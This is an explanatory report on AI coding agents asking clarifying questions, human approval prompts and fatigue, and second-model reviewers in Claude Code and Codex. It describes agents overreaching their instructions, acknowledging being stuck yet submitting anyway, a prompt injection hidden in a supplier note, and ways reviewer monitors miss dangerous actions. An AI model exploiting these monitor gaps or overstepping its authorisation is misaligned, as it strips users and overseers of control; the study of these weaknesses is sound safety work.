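No model passed more than 10% of software tasks when it had to ask. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 28% across both kinds of task. Opus 4.6 scored 24%, a difference within the margin of error.

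Pass rates are low partly because missing one gap fails the whole task, so an agent can notice most gaps and still fail most tasks. An agent that finds each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, would find all four in 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39%.

### Never asking

An agent may fail to ask because it doesn't notice the gap, or because it notices and continues anyway. Trinh and colleagues found both. The GPT models usually carried on with a wrong belief, and giving them a way to ask hardly changed this. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck. In 45% of the failures that an automated judge classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

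Newer models still ask rarely. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that use phones, the best agent asked by default for 44% of the details that only the user could provide.

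An agent can complete a task successfully without resolving an unclear instruction. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents see images from a person's point of view and choose an item for that person on a website. The researchers reviewed 78 successful runs in which the request was ambiguous. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose one. Only three agents had received an answer that made clear which item the person wanted. Most of the successes were lucky guesses, and a test that checks only the final result would reward them.

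Missing restrictions are especially hard to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the restrictions in 48 tasks, and tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four agent programs. When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57 percentage points. When the restrictions were unclear, it fell by only two points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points.

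The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking from runs with complete instructions. They concluded that answers could help agents finish much of the work they had left undone but would not prevent most violations. Presumably, an agent that can finish the task has no reason to ask about a rule it hasn't been given. This is another reason to put important restrictions in the software around the model. How often agents asked depended more on the agent program than on the model, so a developer may be able to get better questions without changing the model.

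### Asking too much or asking the wrong thing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Llama 3.1 asked questions about 93% of complete instructions. Users gain nothing from writing instructions carefully if the agent asks regardless of need. An agent can ask too many questions even when they are relevant. When required to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per task, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked four and obtained nearly as much information.

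Sonnet 4 needed fewer questions because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the most useful questions were specific and concerned what the software should do or how it was failing. Llama often asked questions that were too vague, such as whether any workarounds existed. Deepseek-v2 asked about details of the code that a user might not know. Questions about which files to change helped some of the weaker models, but a capable agent can find the files itself. Qwen sometimes asked where the files were and then searched for them even after being told.

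Agents still often ask poor questions. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to the user's requirements. Some of the questions about things the user had already said were probably reasonable requests for confirmation, since agents asked far more often when a user wanted to review an action first.

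Asking about an omitted requirement doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet it. On information tasks, the final result met the requirement in 10 of the 33 cases in which an agent asked about it. *DSABench* (2026) reports more encouraging results from 105 ambiguous tasks in which the right database depended on what the user meant. When agents could ask one question, their score for choosing the right databases and completing the task rose from zero to between 36% and 38%.

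Training can improve both how many questions an agent asks and how relevant they are. Trinh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, giving it 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received up to one point for the share of gaps it had found. Its questions improved and it completed more tasks. Training on either database or software tasks also helped with the other, which suggests that the model learned something general. But each test set had only 30 tasks, and a simulated person answered any relevant question instantly and correctly.

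### When in a run to ask

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on refunds by quarter, without saying whether she means calendar quarters or the company's financial quarters. Answering a question about this takes her a minute whether the agent asks at step 2 or step 32, but if it guesses and waits until step 32, up to 30 steps of work may have to be redone. If half of such guesses are wrong, the delay wastes up to 15 steps on average. The wrong version may also have spread into charts and other files, and it remains in the model's input, where it can cause further mistakes.

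In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC measured how much the timing of clarification matters. They removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the results show how much it helped, not whether the agents would notice they needed it.

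The effect was clearest on short tasks with an unclear goal. Agents succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time without the missing information and 80% of the time when they had it from the start. The success rate was 78% when they received it 10% of the way through the run and 50% when they received it 30% of the way through. Supplying it after 70% of the run made no difference. When the missing information was the source of the data, supplying it helped less, and the benefit declined more gradually with delay.

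The paper's abstract claims that an answer after the midpoint of a run is worse than none, but its results don't support this as a general rule. On software repairs with an unclear goal, agents that got the answer 90% of the way through the run succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never got it. Late answers are probably more useful there because an agent can often revise code it has already written.

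Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions at any point during 100 simulated office tasks each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a run and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about halfway through, which is late to ask about an unclear goal.

But asking before doing any work is also a mistake, as Claude Opus 4.6's drop from 61% to 11% of gaps shows. The best time to ask is usually after the agent has read what it needs and before it builds anything that depends on the answer. In the report example, the agent can open the sales records, notice that the company's financial year starts in April, and then ask which quarters the manager wants.

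### When to state an assumption instead

An agent that lacks information can keep working without guessing silently. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies how agents respond to missing information. An agent can ask and wait, ask while it continues, state an assumption and continue, treat a guess as fact, or leave out the affected part without explanation.

Stating an assumption works well when the guess is probably right and the work is easy to redo. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the manager wants calendar quarters, a question costs €5, and redoing the report costs €10. If the agent writes "I used calendar quarters" at the top, the average cost is 20% of €10, or €2, so it shouldn't ask. But this assumes that she reads the note, which she may miss if it's on page nine. If she overlooks it half the time and relying on the wrong report costs €100, the average cost rises to €11, and asking is cheaper.

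Some assumptions don't need stating. Ivanova and colleagues argue that a robot shouldn't ask whether to wash vegetables before making a salad, because anyone who wants them unwashed can be expected to say so. They think it should always ask about personal preferences, such as which mug to use. That seems too strict for a mug, since someone who dislikes the choice can pour the coffee into another one. They are rightly more tolerant of obvious questions about safety, because a plate that melts in the microwave is harder to fix than a wrong mug.

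If the agent has to ask a question, it can often continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It could check the refund records for duplicates while the manager decides which quarters she wants. It should still wait before doing anything it can't undo. For example, stating an assumption would not have undone the public GitHub entry that OpenAI's model submitted.

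## What people do when Claude Code asks for approval

A rule for when an agent should ask is useful only if the person considers the question before answering. Most evidence on whether people do comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, its default settings required users to approve each action, such as running a command. Users could tell it to stop asking about a type of command, or turn off all approval prompts.

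### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) divides Claude Code's work into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users worked differently.

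The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that people could give existing models more autonomy than they do. It cites Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours as support, but a 50% chance of failure isn't a good reason to leave the model alone for longer.

People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

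This is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been unusually willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And Anthropic reports the two trends separately, so the data don't show that the people who switched off approvals were watching closely enough to interrupt.

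### Why Claude stops and why people interrupt it

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical background | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
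| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments".

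The study can't show whether Claude asks at the right times because it counts stops without establishing which ones were necessary. Complex tasks involve more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random points would probably ask more questions on them. To judge the timing, researchers would have to identify the points where an answer would have changed the result, then check whether Claude asked there. HiL-Bench does this by putting deliberate gaps in its tasks, and even Claude Opus 4.6 missed many of them.

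The interruptions suggest that Claude Code also misses some good opportunities to ask. When a user interrupts to supply missing context, Claude could sometimes have asked for it earlier. But the same category of interruptions includes corrections of mistakes that Claude had no reason to suspect.

### Nearly every prompt gets a yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users said yes to 97% of approval prompts. They approved only 61% of the plans Claude proposed for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Some of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing any command.

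An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if only three in a hundred deserved a refusal. The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because people can reject a harmless plan when they prefer another approach. A plan also describes the work in ordinary language before the agent starts, so there is more to discuss and the plan is easy to change.

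Survey answers about how carefully people read approval requests are also inconclusive. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work in software and then surveyed others about coding agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

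People may also overestimate how carefully they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. They readily noticed faults that made the tests fail, but when the tests passed, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

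### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

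Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the commands to its automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks each action, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the results follow from these figures:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
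| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer model blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the model wrongly allowed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the reviewer alone.

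Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, where people scrutinize each request less after seeing many of them. But fatigue explains only part of the result. Five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, so a break after every 20 prompts would have left most of the problem in place.

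The decline still matters for deciding whether to ask. Suppose one command in a thousand would cause €2,000 of damage, and reading a prompt takes ten seconds of a programmer's time, worth €0.15. If she catches 17% of dangerous commands, each prompt prevents €0.34 of damage on average and is worth showing. At 5%, it prevents only €0.10, less than her time costs. The cost rule in *Act or Escalate?* treats each question separately, but asking about a harmless command can reduce the attention a person gives to the next question.

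### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default for most individual and team customers. Six months earlier, it had argued against regulations that would require people to approve every action. Anthropic didn't list the dangerous commands in the August post, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also didn't state whether the command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, some of the decline during a session could come from differences between the testers.

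The more serious problem is that the testers worked in an artificial environment and could reasonably assume that nothing important was at risk, unlike a programmer using an agent on her own database. Of the programmers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission when an agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

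So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often programmers would refuse a dangerous command in their own projects. The comparison with the automated reviewer is more robust, because the testers would have had to refuse six and a half times as often to match it. Even if programmers refused four times as often in their own projects as the testers did, they would stop only 54% of dangerous commands.

The comparison does leave out harmless commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this experiment but been useless in practice, so readers also need the false positive rate to interpret the 89%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the reviewer would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

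Independent experiments have found that people do better than Anthropic's testers, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven 60% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94% of the time. Most (79%) refused to let the assistant post publicly about the trip, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm the flight. That call was also outside the task, but many people would probably welcome it, so approving it isn't clearly a mistake.

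Yan's experiment also suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask", and then saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18. Yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The reason isn't clear, but setting the rules themselves may have made people feel that the assistant was already under control.

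### What the prompt shows

People can't refuse a dangerous action if the approval prompt doesn't reveal the danger. Suppose a user lets an agent send her auditor the totals from some invoices, but not the invoices themselves. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. She has already approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the recipient and file name gives her no reason to object.

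*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and tests four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first kind gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth arranged the same information around a sentence about the likely consequence, for example, that the attachment contained raw invoice data.

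| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Instructions, history and consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, and the volunteers weren't reviewing their own agents' work. Better prompts also take longer to read. At 100 prompts a day, the fourth kind would take 28 minutes more than the first. The extra time would be hard to justify for routine commands but easy for a few important ones.

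*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine command, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. The reports don't measure how common such accidents are, but they suggest that frequent, obscure prompts lead people to switch the prompts off.

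### Rare dangers and reliable machines

Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments in the 1940s. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people get significantly worse at noticing infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they keep watch. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this pattern.

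People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. In a study described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners and describes it as difficult to mitigate. One likely cause is that people's attention drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases that conclusion on an experiment with 60 people.

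The rarity of dangerous commands may help explain why Anthropic's testers did so much worse than the participants in the independent experiments. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and seven of Yan's 18 actions went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary use. The studies also differed in their tasks, participants and kinds of danger, so rarity is probably not the whole explanation.

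A related problem is complacency, in which people check an automated system too rarely and so miss its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. So as agents improve, the people who approve their actions will probably get worse at catching the remaining mistakes, and their approval will add less protection. Better agents can still be safer overall. If an agent proposes a tenth as many dangerous commands and its reviewer's catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, the number that get through still falls by almost 90%.

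The obvious response is to ask less often and reserve people's attention for actions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and argues that a reviewer who sees five requests may stop an attack that another reviewer, tired after hundreds of approvals, would let through. In Anthropic's February sample of nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If software could identify those reliably, it could ask about fewer than one action in a hundred. However, Claude classified the actions without always knowing what happened outside the conversation, and Yan's results show that people can still approve too much when they see fewer prompts.

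Attackers could also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. A fixed limit on the number of prompts wouldn't solve this by itself, because an attacker could use up the allowed prompts on trivial requests before making the dangerous one.

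### Where people still step in

People are more useful when they can contribute something the agent doesn't know. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looks at how the company's research staff used coding agents between January and July. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

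The figure comes from OpenAI's own classification, which used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out uncertain cases. The figure also doesn't separate interventions that rescued a task from those that changed the request or only saved time. Some of the tasks might have succeeded without help.

A success rate that includes human help can greatly overstate what an agent would achieve alone. Suppose agents complete 60% of tasks when people can step in, and people intervene in half of the successes. Unattended, the agents would still complete 60% if none of that help was necessary, but only 30% if all of it was. A company deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight needs to know how often it would succeed alone on the company's own tasks, and can find out only by letting some of them run without help.

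The need for help seems to be falling, though even expert users still step in. Among Anthropic's staff, who know the tool unusually well, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

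## When a second model approves actions in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic previewed auto mode, an automated reviewer for Claude Code, on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI released its own reviewer, Auto-review for Codex, about a month later. Many users had already turned off approval prompts, so without a reviewer, their agents' actions often went unchecked.

### How auto mode handles one action

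Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of mistakes by its agents. A programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate version of a program. Some branches exist only on her computer, and others are on a server that her colleagues use too. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

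Most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program. Claude Code then lets the agent read and search files, which changes nothing, and edit files inside the project, since the user can inspect and undo those edits later. A few sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions.

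The command to delete branches matches none of these exemptions, so it goes to the reviewer, a separate Claude model that checks it in up to two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass here, so the review is usually fast and uses little compute. If the first stage results in a block, the model gets the same input again and reasons before making a final decision.

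The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised deleting the branches, not just whether doing so would serve her goal. Here it refuses because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and she may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

After a refusal, the run continues. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent might delete only the local branches, or show the user a list of the ones on the server and ask which she wants to remove. If she then names the branches to delete, the reviewer should allow it, because a user can override most blocks by describing the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does. By default,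 the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks for it, so she would have to run the command herself or leave auto mode.

In March, the agent also received the reviewer's reason. Since then, Anthropic has replaced the reason in most sessions with the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This gives the agent less help finding a safer alternative.

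### What the reviewer can read

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes, so that the agent can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user has already agreed. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file could contain text meant to influence the reviewer.

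Anthropic tried giving the reviewer other combinations of information. When the reviewer could read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, a reviewer that doesn't see the results can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since filled one gap by having Claude Code check for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and pass what it finds to the reviewer.

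The same approach helps when Claude delegates part of a task to another agent. That agent receives Claude's instructions as if they came from a user, so everything it does can look authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote.

Auto mode also enforces limits that a user states in conversation. If she writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to send code to the server until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the reason for it no longer applies. This would have helped enforce Jason Lemkin's code freeze, because a second model would have compared each reviewed command with his warning. But the limit exists only in the conversation, which Claude Code shortens on a long run to make room. This can remove the message that stated the limit, much as Summer Yue's email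 agent lost hers. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings to block anything that must never happen.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March, Anthropic published results for 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and 52 overreaching actions that employees had refused or Anthropic had flagged afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (false positives) | Overreaching actions allowed (false negatives) |
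|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check released all but about 40 of the 850 ordinary actions that the first check had wrongly flagged. But it also released about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the first check had caught.

The 17% is only about nine actions. With a sample of 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

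Most refusals may still be mistakes, because overreaching actions are rare. Suppose one reviewed action in a thousand overreaches. In 10,000 actions, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten that overreach and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six refusals would be wrong. But a wrong refusal usually only makes the agent try once more. That is much less of a burden than approval prompts, which would require the user to review all 10,000 actions.

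In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change). The reviewer detects that the agent is about to force-push, but accepts the request as permission. It can make the same mistake when the user approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

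This is hard to fix because the reviewer doesn't know what the user wants. It can't find out by reasoning more about the command, and the conversation may not contain the answer. The user could answer in a few seconds, but auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. That seems a mistake for irreversible actions, where asking the user is the best remedy for the reviewer's main weakness.

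GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, leaves more decisions to the user. Thomas, in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, describes an assisted mode that became generally available on 26 October 2026. A model approves the requests it considers clearly safe, and the others wait for a person. How often that person is interrupted depends on how many requests the model considers doubtful. If Claude Code sent a person every action its first check flagged, she would get about 850 prompts per 10,000 ordinary actions. If it sent only the actions its second check still blocked, she would get about 40, but she would never see the dangerous actions that the second check had let through.

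### When refusals pile up

If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals, but not the total.

False positives alone should rarely trigger either limit. If they occurred independently at a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average to reach 20 of them (20/0.004), and the chance that three particular actions in a row would all be false positives is about one in 16 million.

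In practice, refusals are probably not independent. If the reviewer hasn't been told that a storage server belongs to the company, it may refuse every upload to it, and the agent could reach the limit of three within a minute. Anthropic writes that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. An administrator can fix this by listing trusted servers and services. Asking the user is useful here even if the agent has done nothing wrong, because it exposes missing information that would otherwise keep causing refusals.

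The limits also matter when the reviewer is right to refuse. An agent that has proposed three overreaching actions has probably misunderstood its task, and the reviewer may not catch the fourth. If the reviewer misses 17% of such actions, and the misses are independent, it would catch four out of four only 47% of the time.

When nobody is present, a run can't go back to asking a person for approval. In March, Claude Code terminated such a run when it reached a limit. By September, Anthropic's documentation described Claude skipping the refused action and continuing to work. Terminating a run can waste hours of good work because of a few false alarms. Continuing avoids that but leaves unattended runs without that limit. A better design would save a checkpoint, pause the run and alert somebody, as LangGraph allows.

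### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. By default, the agent can read files, change files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. Anything beyond that needs approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes how a second agent gives or refuses that approval in place of the user.

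One argument for having a separate model approve the main agent's actions is that training rewards the main agent for finishing the task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead.

In an illustration drawn from OpenAI's internal use, the sandbox allowed 9,280 of 10,000 actions without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user got three questions instead of 720. The proportions depend on the kind of work and on how much the sandbox allows.

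Codex's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically receives the results of relevant tool calls and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It could therefore check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's reviewer can't do, but it is also more exposed to misleading text. Neither company has published a test comparing the two approaches on the same actions.

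After a refusal, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reason and tells it not to pursue the same result by other means. The agent must find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. A user who disagrees with the refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then takes the approval into account but can still refuse. Such an approval is much narrower than a rule that allows every similar command in future.

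Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The second limit suits long runs better than Claude Code's limit of 20 refusals in total. With a steady rate of false positives, any session that lasts long enough will reach 20 refusals, even if nothing is going wrong. Ten refusals in 50 reviews is a 20% refusal rate, which indicates trouble however long the run has lasted.

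The sandbox makes review much less work, but it also lets some destructive commands run unreviewed. Auto-review doesn't check a command that deletes files in a folder the agent may change, because that command doesn't need permission to leave the sandbox. A programmer with no other copy of those files could lose them without a review or an approval prompt.

### Comparing the two companies' figures

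Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. The companies measured different things, so their results don't establish that Codex's reviewer catches more than Anthropic's or interferes slightly more often.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions refused | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| How the company measured this | Real actions by Anthropic's staff | Real requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI's staff had approved |
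| Overreaching actions allowed | 17% | 9.7% |
| How the company measured this | 52 real cases | Synthetic cases |

Codex's sandbox has already let through the most routine actions, so the remaining requests are probably harder to judge. Some of the 0.9% may also have been correct refusals, since people approve actions they should refuse. Auto-review refused only 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox.

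The results for overreaching actions are even harder to compare. The danger may be clearer in an invented case than in a real one, where the agent is trying to help and the user has said something that resembles permission. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, a third of its miss rate on real overreaching actions. The two tests also covered different kinds of action, so the use of synthetic cases may not explain the whole gap. Both companies' figures are also old, since Anthropic has changed its reviewer's model and rules, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August.

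Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment in which the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

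*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found a smaller benefit. It used 682 programming tasks in which an agent could do harm while carrying out a legitimate request, for example by deleting data or exposing a password. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. But the agent completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44% compared with 57%.

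The researchers used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's own reviewer. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, which may explain part of the difference. The test is better evidence about the general design of having a second model approve actions, and it suggests that a reviewer that reads only the conversation and the command can miss a lot.

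Wu and colleagues propose showing the reviewer what a command does. Their system runs the command in an isolated environment and reports the important effects, such as which files changed. It keeps the result if the reviewer approves and restores the earlier state otherwise. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code with this system, using the same agent and the same OpenAI model, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The method works well for files, which the system can restore, but a refund agent can't send a payment to see what happens and then take it back.

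### Limiting access instead

Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and he would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Where possible, limiting an agent's access is a stronger protection than having a second model review its actions. A reviewer that misses 17% of overreaching actions will eventually allow one, but an agent without a password for the live database can't delete it, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. Replit took this approach when it separated its agent from live data. Access limits also don't require judging what the user meant, which is where Anthropic's reviewer most often fails.

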